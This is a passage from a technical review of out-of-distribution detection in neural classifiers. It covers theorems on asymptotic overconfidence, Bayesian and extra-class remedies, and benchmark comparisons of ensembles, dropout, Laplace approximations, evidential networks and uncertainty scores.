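- the mutual information.

As the feature grows, each of these scores approaches a fixed value. The proof requires that, in the last region of every member, each logit has a non-zero slope in every feature. It does not cover the maximum logit, energy, or distances and densities in feature space.

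A fixed score can still be useful. Ulmer and Cinà's proof that confidence tends to 1 applies only to a single network in which no two logits have the same slope in the growing feature. An ensemble's limit depends on which classes its members choose. Suppose each of five members becomes certain of one of two classes. If all five choose cardiomegaly, the ensemble's confidence is 1 and its mutual information is 0, so a threshold on either score would accept the input. If three choose cardiomegaly and two choose pneumothorax, the confidence is 0.6 and the mutual information is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69, so a threshold on either would probably reject it.

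Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, a stronger claim than the theorem proves. Whether an ensemble fails depends on whether its members agree far from the data. They would agree in the one-dimensional example, because every member has to learn that larger x means the second class. Disagreement is more plausible in directions along which the training data hardly vary, because the data barely constrain the slopes there and leave them largely random.

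Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The single network, the dropout network and the ordinary ensemble all had large, open-ended areas of constant certainty. An ensemble trained to make its members differ also had such areas, but to a lesser degree. The tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues with extreme values in patient records, described earlier, are consistent with the single-network result.

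### A ceiling from averaging over weights

Bayesian averaging adds something that an ensemble of five lacks, which is a whole continuum of possible slopes. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class ReLU networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. They used the approximation given earlier for the last-layer Laplace method, in which the confidence is roughly

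σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here m is the average lead of the favoured class's logit and v is the variance of that lead. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to the distance. The square root of v does too, because the distance multiplies the uncertainty in the slope. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence levels off below 1.

In the one-dimensional example, replace the slope of 2 with a Gaussian that has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Then m = 2x and v = x², and as x grows the confidence approaches

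σ(2 / √(π/8)) = σ(3.19) ≈ 0.96

The ceiling is below 1, but a filter with τ = 0.95 still accepts every point beyond about x = 3.8. The approximation also slightly understates the limiting confidence. As x goes to infinity, the predicted probability for each sampled slope approaches 0 or 1, so the exact average approaches the probability that the slope is positive, which is 0.977.

For a last-layer Gaussian with mean vector μ, the theorem gives the upper bound

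σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where λ is the variance of the weights in the direction in which they are least uncertain. The bound is useful only if λ is large relative to ‖μ‖². If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5 instead of 1, the ceiling would rise to 0.998. More training data usually narrow the distribution over the weights and therefore raise the ceiling. One can lower it by choosing a wider prior, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. They therefore chose the prior's width by asking for good predictions on familiar validation images and high entropy on images of random noise.

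Their tests of distant inputs used the same kind of noise, multiplied by 100 for two-class networks and by 2,000 for networks with more classes. For the classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes, the last-layer Laplace method raised the AUROC from 0.11 to 0.995. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC rose from 0.11 to 1.00. But on the ten MNIST digits, the same method left the average confidence on scaled noise at 99.9% and the AUROC at 0.10. A Laplace approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, reached 0.97 there. The theorem covers only two classes, so the MNIST failure does not contradict it, but it shows that the last-layer method does not always help with more classes.

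Gains on ordinary outliers were much smaller. For the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 against house numbers and from 0.919 to 0.927 against photographs of scenes.

The ceiling exists because the variance grows only with the square of the distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, made it grow with the cube. They add a random function to each logit. Its mean is zero, and its variance is almost zero near the training data but increases rapidly further out. One can think of the function as the sum of infinitely many small ReLU units placed at regular intervals, with more units contributing uncertainty the further out an input lies. The ratio of m to √v then shrinks like 1/√x, and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes. The method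 leaves the average logits unchanged and works on an already trained network.

The table shows the confidence in the one-dimensional example under each treatment. The last column adds a variance of 0.1x³, chosen for illustration.

| x | Single network | T = 10 | Averaged over weights | Averaged, with cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training data) | 0.881 | 0.550 | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.731 | 0.954 | 0.926 |
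| 50 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 | 0.960 | 0.786 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 0.961 | 0.579 |

Even in the last column, the confidence is higher at x = 5 than at the training data. A threshold of 0.84, low enough to accept the examples at x = 1, accepts everything out to about x = 27. The theorem guarantees that the confidence eventually falls, but the filter works only if the confidence is below the threshold at the distances where outliers occur in practice.

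Kristiadi and colleagues had the same difficulty, because the added function had little effect near the data. They therefore also applied it to the network's hidden layers, where an outlier may lie further from the training examples than in the raw image. With the width tuned on noise images, the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets fell from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100, compared with the last-layer Laplace method alone, but calibration on in-distribution images became slightly worse. Tuning on outliers closer to the training data improved detection further and made calibration worse still.

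### Bounded logits and an extra class

A single network can also avoid the problem without any averaging. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, start from the observation that confidence can tend to 1 only if one logit pulls infinitely far ahead of all the others. They prevent this with an additional "none of these" class whose logit is

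z_none(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ positive

The φⱼ(x) are the features that enter the last layer. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, but the extra class's logit grows with their squares, so it must eventually exceed the others. Suppose the two classes in the one-dimensional example have logits of −x and x, and the extra class has a logit of 0.1x² − 5. At x = 1, the extra class has a probability of 0.2%. Beyond about x = 13.7, it is the most probable class, and the system rejects the input.

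Rashid and colleagues prove that, with this extra class, no ordinary class can reach a probability of 1 in the limit, whatever the network. For ReLU networks, they prove that the extra class becomes the most probable class for almost every input once the input is scaled up far enough. Because the proofs don't cover nearby outliers, the researchers also train the extra class on 300,000 varied images.

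The table shows the FPR95 on random noise with pixel values multiplied by 10,000, and the average FPR95 on six more realistic test sets, two of which consist of noise within the normal pixel range.

| Method | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, scaled noise | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| DDU (feature density) | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 66.0% |
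| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Energy, fine-tuned on outliers | 100% | 15.6% | 100% | 49.4% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

The energy score fails on scaled noise for much the same reason as confidence. If any class's logit has a positive slope in the last region, that logit grows without limit as the input is scaled up. The energy then falls without limit, so the score rates the input as strongly in-distribution.

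In this table, a method's performance on distant inputs is a poor guide to its performance on realistic ones. Outlier exposure accepts all the scaled noise but only 11.7% of the realistic outliers for CIFAR-10, while DDU rejects all the scaled noise but accepts 38.0% of the realistic outliers. The two kinds of extra class differ on scaled noise, where only the squared features provide a guarantee, but perform about equally on realistic outliers. They seem to beat ordinary confidence on realistic outliers because they were trained with outlier images.

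Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, prevents the problem. It rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, so multiplying the input by a huge number no longer makes them huge, and the logits that follow stay bounded. Batch normalisation does not prevent the problem, because it rescales by constants fitted to the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek and Whittle (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the output of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence bounded on every input, while many such networks without one can produce extremely large outputs. They found the same in experiments with networks of finite width.

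Hein and colleagues' theorem therefore does not apply to many current architectures. But a bound on the logits keeps confidence low only if the bound is small. With two classes, a logit difference of 10 still gives a confidence of 0.99995.

### Exact Bayesian inference on outliers

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even the exact posterior of a Bayesian neural network need not be uncertain on outliers. Nobody can compute that posterior for a large network, but the approximations used instead may not be the cause when the network misses outliers. They begin with a thought experiment in which only two hypotheses are possible, and the two make different predictions for every input. A few observations identify the correct hypothesis, and after that no uncertainty remains for any input, even in regions with no observations.

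A straight line through the origin behaves similarly. If f(x) = wx, a noise-free observation of f(1) determines w exactly, and therefore f(1,000) as well. This certainty is justified if the function is such a line, but it doesn't indicate that 1,000 is unlike the training data. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much remains unknown about the function given the prior and the data, which may have little to do with how unusual an input is.

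To test realistic architectures without approximation, D'Angelo and Henning used the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network, with a suitable prior, is a Gaussian process. Exact inference is then possible, at least when one treats the task as regression, with class labels as numbers. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the prior ties together the outputs at two inputs, and the posterior variance at a new input x is

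k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the βᵢ depend on the training data. For the radial-basis kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), the first term is always 1 and the sum is large only near training examples. With one noise-free training example and ℓ = 1, the variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. The variance behaves roughly like a constant minus the density of the training data, which is what an outlier detector needs.

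For ReLU networks, the first term changes from input to input, and D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel did not behave like a measure of distance. In their plots for two clusters of points in a plane, the resulting uncertainty followed the data much less closely than with the radial-basis kernel. They got similar plots for networks of ordinary width when they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow method. Replacing ReLU with a cosine or a radial-basis function restored most of the desirable behaviour. Two priors over the weights that fitted the same data well also gave very different uncertainty away from it.

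The evidence from images is thinner. They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer to distinguish two handwritten digits, using 1,000 images. The most uncertain test image of a familiar digit received a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain test image of clothing, but such a pair can exist even when a detector has a high AUROC. In an earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) described their results as limited to low-dimensional problems. The argument does establish that Bayesian inference alone guarantees nothing about outliers, but experiments are needed to determine how often this is a problem in realistic networks.

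D'Angelo and Henning also describe a conflict between detecting outliers and generalising well. They fitted periodic data with a radial-basis kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel ruled out functions that did not repeat, which cut the error on held-out data from 0.029 to 0.014 but also kept the model's confidence high far outside the range of the data. If the function really is periodic, the predictions there are right and a filter should accept them, but the confidence is misplaced for kinds of input to which the function does not apply.

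### Images and realistic outliers

The scaling theorems apply to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be multiplied by at most 1.25 before it leaves that range. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. Patient records fit the theorem's assumptions better, because a mistyped value can be almost any size.

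The median factor by which random noise had to be multiplied to raise the network's confidence to 99.9% was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. After the results were clipped back to the range from 0 to 1, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. The clipped images are valid but strange, because at a factor of 8.1, for example, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to exactly 1 and makes the picture almost white.

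The same networks were far from certain on ordinary outliers. The table shows some of the results, with confidence as the score. The noise consists of blurred random patterns and blurred images with shuffled pixels.

| Training data | OOD data | Average confidence, ID | Average confidence, OOD | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.991 | 0.654 | 0.972 | 12.1% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.991 | 0.821 | 0.883 | 37.4% |
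| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.732 | 0.938 | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.949 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.949 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.751 | 0.570 | 0.710 | 86.5% |

Average confidence was lower on every OOD dataset than on familiar images, the opposite of what happens as inputs move infinitely far from the training data. The filter could still perform poorly. With the CIFAR-10 network, it accepted most of the outliers in all three of that network's rows in the table.

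Hein and colleagues then adjusted the noise images by at most 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence rose from 0.825 to 1.000, and the AUROC fell to 0.035. They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise even after such adjustments. This raised the AUROC on adjusted noise to 0.999 and cut the FPR95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%, but the FPR95 was still 71.1% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. Scaling the inputs could still make the new network certain, as the theorem implies, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

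Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, try to explain why softmax confidence detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as it does. They note that it typically reaches an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 on image benchmarks, although it was not designed to detect such inputs. They attribute this performance to two tendencies of trained networks.

One concerns the last layer. Each class has a weight vector there, and its logit is

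zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖φ‖ · cos θₖ

where φ is the feature vector of the input and θₖ is the angle between φ and wₖ. Training tends to make the weight vectors equally long and to spread them evenly, which leaves a large low-confidence area between the classes. To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues fixed the weight vectors in various arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three MNIST digits. Accuracy was above 99% in every case. The AUROC against pictures of clothing was 0.989 with evenly spread vectors and between 0.70 and 0.74 with three uneven arrangements.

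The other tendency concerns the features. A network learns to respond to patterns that distinguish its own classes, and an unrelated image rarely contains them in the usual strength and combination. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class. If all the weight vectors have length 1 and φ is equally far in angle from every class except the nearest, the confidence is

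1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖φ‖ · (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

with θ the angle to the nearest class. For ten classes, a familiar image with ‖φ‖ = 10 and cos θ = 0.9 has a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length reduces it to 0.95, and lowering cos θ to 0.4 as well reduces it to 0.59.

On this account, low-dimensional examples such as the one with a gap of 2x are misleading because they give the network no patterns to extract. The features are little more than rescaled inputs, and the easiest way to create an outlier is to magnify a training example. Pearce and colleagues question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as OOD. As a broader test, they gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 × 9 pixels. The images it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained features that resembled digits.

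They then estimated how much different causes contribute when confidence fails. They trained networks on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as outliers. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, and a density fitted to the features had 0.926. They attribute this 4.2-point gap both to outliers that land beyond the familiar clusters, where softmax is too confident, and to familiar images that are ambiguous. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to outliers whose features coincide with those of familiar images. If they are right, the failure described by Hein and colleagues accounts for well under half of the loss on such benchmarks. The split depends on how well the fitted density matches the true one, because their method counts any error in the fit as overlap.

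Better features can fix overlap, but changing the last layer cannot, because no function of the features can separate two inputs that have the same features. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.990 for confidence and 1.000 for the density. They used five specialised datasets, including satellite images, flowers and pets, and tested each against the other four as outliers. These outliers are far OOD, and detecting a fracture film among other chest X-rays is much harder.

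## Benchmark comparisons of the three families

The proofs concern inputs extremely far from the training data, so they do not show which family filters realistic outliers best. To find out, researchers train several methods on the same data, with the same architecture where possible, and test them on the same outliers.

### Digits mixed with letters

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout in the 2016 paper that proposed deep ensembles. They trained small networks, with three hidden layers of 200 units, on MNIST digits and tested them on a mix of new digits and NotMNIST images, which show letters, so every answer to a letter is wrong. They raised the threshold τ from 0 to 1 and measured each method's accuracy on the inputs whose confidence exceeded it.

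If confidence works as a filter, accuracy should rise with the threshold τ, because the threshold removes the letters first. With dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds because many letters still received high confidence. The ensembles did much better. Entropy on the letters explains the difference. Both methods had low entropy on digits, but on letters the ensemble's entropy rose quickly as members were added, while dropout's rose slowly with the number of passes and stayed near zero for a group of letters. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

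The same thing happened when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. They also trained ensembles on the dog classes of ImageNet and tested them on the other classes, but did not compare them with dropout. Uncertainty on the unfamiliar images increased with the number of ensemble members.

Adding members also made the classifier more accurate. On the full ImageNet task, the error fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so going from one network to five accounted for nearly nine tenths of the improvement. The OOD results are less precise because the paper presents them as plots without an AUROC. Dropout was the only Bayesian approximation in those tests.

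### Corrupted images, text and advertising

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared more methods on more kinds of data. They tested a single network with and without temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble of ten, and variational inference. They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer only. The data were:

- **Digits:** MNIST, rotated or moved sideways by increasing amounts, with NotMNIST letters as outliers.
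- **Photographs:** CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. House numbers served as outliers for the CIFAR-10 networks.
- **Text:** posts from 10 of 20 newsgroups, with the other 10 groups and sentences from an unrelated collection as outliers.
- **Advertising:** 37 million records of whether someone clicked on an online advert. To simulate change over time, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.
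- **Genomics:** DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, with 60 other classes as outliers.

Corrupted photographs and advertising records still have correct labels, so this part of the study concerns covariate shift and can measure calibration. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the shifted test sets, so a quarter of the sets had a higher ECE than either figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Adverts: median | Adverts: upper quartile |
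|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Single, scaled | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Variational, last layer only | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

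Temperature scaling lost much of its benefit as the shift grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the single network's median ECE by 61% but its upper quartile by only 38%, and on ImageNet it cut them by 29% and 21%. On the advertising data it made calibration worse. These results fit Li and Hoiem's later finding that a temperature fitted on familiar images is too low for unfamiliar ones.

On photographs, the ensemble had its clearest lead under strong shift. On adverts, it was no better calibrated than the single network, and dropout did best. The ensemble still had the best Brier score there for most amounts of shift. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, so it improves with accuracy as well as calibration. The median score was 0.366 for the ensemble, 0.373 for dropout and 0.385 for the single network (lower is better).

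Variational inference outperformed the other methods only on MNIST, where it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems. On CIFAR-10, they had to restrict it to one layer in each block of the network, and it failed outright on adverts. They warn that the methods' ranking on MNIST is a poor guide to their ranking on other datasets, which is a reason to discount the many uncertainty papers that test only on digits.

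Most of the methods were highly confident about the NotMNIST letters, which are fully OOD for a digit classifier. Variational inference was the least confident. On house numbers, the temperature-scaled CIFAR-10 network had the highest entropy, followed by a group of methods that included the ensemble. The two last-layer methods did worse than an ordinary network. A high temperature also raises the entropy of familiar images, so high entropy on outliers isn't enough for a filter.

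The text and genomics results are more informative, because Ovadia and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measured accuracy above each threshold, as in the digit test. Ensembles were clearly best on both, but on the DNA sequences even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the inputs that passed a confidence threshold of 0.9.

Adding members to the ensemble continued to help up to 50, but most of the gain came from the first five. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not produce the same gain, so the extra parameters alone do not seem to account for the ensemble's lead.

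### Unseen classes from ImageNet

When the outliers come from a different dataset, a network may detect them by incidental features such as image quality. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, avoided this by taking both the ID and OOD classes from ImageNet. They used a trained network to compute the average features of each of the 1,000 classes, then built a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar classes. They took 266 classes from one side of the tree's first split as ID and 266 from the other side as OOD.

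The comparison covered eight training algorithms, including ordinary training, dropout, Mixup, soft labels and MIMO. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, while soft labels replace the target probability of 1 with a lower number. A MIMO network takes several images at once and predicts a label for each. At test time, it takes copies of the same image and averages the predictions, so a single network acts as a small ensemble.

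Belghazi and Lopez-Paz trained each algorithm 60 times, covering two network sizes, five settings of the training parameters, three random splits of the data, and training with and without spectral normalisation. They then scored the results with six uncertainty measures, including confidence, entropy and a density fitted to the features, and entropy did best. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID validation images, so their results also show how a working filter would behave. These are the figures for the larger network, a ResNet-50, without spectral normalisation and with entropy as the score.

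| Training | AUROC, one model | AUROC, five models | Outliers rejected, one model | Outliers rejected, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.869 | 0.874 | 38.2% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary, temperature-scaled | 0.864 | 0.864 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Dropout | 0.859 | 0.872 | 35.7% | 37.3% |
| Mixup | 0.860 | 0.870 | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| Soft labels | 0.843 | 0.856 | 31.8% | 33.5% |
| MIMO | 0.871 | 0.858 | 40.3% | 33.6% |

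A single MIMO network was the only method that clearly beat an ordinary network, and the margin was small. It rejected 40.3% of the outliers, while the ordinary network rejected 38.2%. Every method let through roughly 60% or more of the outliers.

Two further algorithms in the study train the classifier in the ordinary way and add a separate network that produces its own uncertainty score. When entropy is used as the score instead, they are effectively repeats of ordinary training, so they give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Their single models had AUROCs of 0.860 and 0.859, compared with 0.869 for the run labelled as ordinary, and they rejected 35.8% and 36.5% of the outliers. Repeating the same training therefore changed the results about as much as switching to Mixup or dropout.

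Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommend calibrated ensembles of ordinary networks or a single MIMO network. They state that combining five models improved every OOD metric for every algorithm except MIMO. In their table, AUROC without temperature scaling rose by 0.005 to 0.013, but the share of outliers that the ordinary network rejected fell slightly. With temperature scaling, the ordinary network's AUROC was 0.864 with either one model or five. At a working threshold, an ensemble brought almost no benefit on these data. The ensemble members differed in their training parameters as well as their random initializations, so these were not quite standard ensembles.

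Mutual information, the score they used specifically for dropout and ensembles, did worse than entropy. They also could not get competitive results from feature densities or from a radial-basis network, which is in theory better suited to inputs far from the training data. They suspect that radial-basis networks are hard to train at this scale and that 266 classes are too many for feature densities.

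### Results from 2026

The ensemble's advantage is easier to see on smaller images. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (January 2026) trained ResNet-18-type networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, using confidence as the score. The ensembles had four members, and dropout used four passes. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | FPR95 | Training time |
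|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | 0.893 | 31.8% | 15 min |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 0.884 | 32.4% | 18 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 0.888 | 29.7% | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 0.924 | 19.9% | 75 min |

The deep ensemble let through a fifth of the house numbers and the single network almost a third. With 95% confidence intervals of ±2.4 and ±7.1 percentage points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Dropout was better calibrated than the single network on in-distribution images but no better at detecting outliers, another case where better calibration did not come with better filtering.

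BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network. On house numbers its mutual information was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble, so its members hardly ever disagreed. Part of the reason is how little they can differ. In a layer with m × n weights, member i has the weights

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where W is shared, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and the vectors rᵢ and sᵢ belong to the member. Four members of a 512 × 512 layer have about 266,000 adjustable numbers between them, while four independent networks have more than a million. In a separate test on MNIST, the members' weights were almost identical after training and so were their answers.

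BatchEnsemble may do better in other settings, since Zamyatin and colleagues note that its inventors used larger networks and trained them for much longer. A variant that rescales the individual entries of the image filters raised the AUROC to 0.911 and lowered the FPR95 to 23.1%, but accuracy fell to 93.1%.

The broadest recent comparison is the *probly* benchmark, in which Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods against an ordinary network. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ImageNet had two near-OOD sets, one with classes chosen to look like ImageNet's and one in which people checked that no image shows any of the 1,000 classes. Its far-OOD sets consist of wildlife photographs and close-ups of textures. They scored each method using the measure of epistemic uncertainty that its own paper recommends, which is mutual information for ensembles and most Bayesian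 networks.

They also tested selective classification, using total uncertainty as the score. They report accuracy on the answered ID images, averaged over rejection rates from zero to nearly 100%. All OOD figures below are AUROCs, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ImageNet: selective | ImageNet: near OOD | ImageNet: far OOD | CIFAR-10: near OOD | CIFAR-10: far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
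| Single, temperature-scaled | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational inference | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
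| Laplace | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Subensemble | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The deep ensemble beat the single network in every column, but on near OOD images from ImageNet the gain was only 0.006, and training took about eight times as long. This result may understate what ensembles can do there because, to save computation, all ten ImageNet members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. On CIFAR-10, where each member had its own random start, the gain on near OOD images was 0.029.

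The Bayesian methods had no consistent advantage. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet but did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. Variational inference did worse than the single network on near-OOD images for both datasets. Dropout made little difference on ImageNet and worsened results on CIFAR-10.

DDU's results show how much the number of classes can matter. With ten classes, its feature density came close to the ensemble on near OOD and beat it on far OOD, using one forward pass. With 1,000 classes, it scored almost 0.1 lower than the ordinary network on near OOD, which fits the trouble Belghazi and Lopez-Paz had with densities.

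Temperature scaling raised the AUROC on ImageNet by 0.011 for near-OOD inputs and 0.024 for far-OOD inputs, more than it did in most of the earlier experiments. It also lowered the selective classification result, so reordering the scores made outliers easier to detect but the network's own mistakes harder to detect.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are single networks that try to express a lack of evidence directly, and they did badly. In evidential deep learning, the network turns each logit into an amount of evidence:

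αₖ = exp(zₖ) + 1

The probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α, and the uncertainty is K divided by the same sum. With the cardiomegaly film's logits of 2.0 and 0.5, the α are 8.39 and 2.65. The sum is 11.04, so the probability of cardiomegaly is 0.76 and the uncertainty is 2/11.04 = 0.18. If both logits were −2, the α would be 1.14 each and the uncertainty 0.88. Unlike softmax probabilities, this uncertainty can distinguish strong evidence for both classes from weak evidence for both.

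A posterior network instead gets its evidence from a density. It estimates how many training examples of each class have features like those of the new input. For an outlier, this number should be close to zero.

On ImageNet, both methods did worse than the confidence-like scores of an ordinary network, and the posterior network was close to chance. A later version of the posterior network had AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220 on CIFAR-10, so it usually rated outliers as more familiar than the test images. Hofman and colleagues think this supports earlier criticism that evidential networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The loss only rewards good predictions on training data and does not require the evidence to be low elsewhere.

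In selective classification on ImageNet, the ordinary network scored 0.927, and only six of the 23 other methods did better. The deep ensemble scored highest, at 0.935. Someone who only wants a classifier to abstain on difficult but familiar images therefore gains little from the more elaborate methods.

### The choice of score

The last row of the benchmark table uses the same trained ensemble as the row above it and differs only in how it combines the members' predictions into a score. The lowest and highest probabilities that any member assigns to each class set the limits for that class. All the distributions within these limits form a credal set, and the score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. For two members with probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.45), the score is 0.688 − 0.056 = 0.632, while their mutual information is 0.167. The credal score depends on the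 extremes, so a single member with low confidence can raise it a lot.

On near OOD images from ImageNet, switching to this score improved the AUROC by 0.017, almost three times as much as replacing the single network with the ensemble. The choice of score mattered even more for the subensemble. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information was no better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.5, but its total uncertainty reached 0.994 in selective classification. The predictions evidently contained useful information that the disagreement between its output layers did not capture.

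A table that ranks methods also ranks scores. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) argue that no score is best for every task. For selective classification, they prove that it is best to answer inputs in order of increasing expected loss. Suppose three films have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If the system answers them in that order, the average error after one, two and three answers is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.27. In the opposite order it is 0.50, 0.35 and 0.27, which is higher until all three are answered. When the loss counts mistakes, the expected loss is 1 minus the probability of being right, so the ensemble's ordinary confidence is the natural score, provided its probabilities are good enough to put the inputs in the right order.

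The proof doesn't cover outliers, so they ran experiments on those. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and compared three measures of disagreement: mutual information, the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and their mean, and the top-class measure from the split of confidence described earlier. The AUROCs against CIFAR-100 and house numbers were as follows.

| Method | OOD data | Mutual information | Squared distance | Top-class disagreement |
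|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Laplace | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Ensemble of five | CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Dropout | House numbers | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| Laplace | House numbers | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Ensemble of five | House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information performed best in every comparison. Which method looked best also depended on the measure. The ensemble led with mutual information, and the Laplace approximation led with top-class disagreement.

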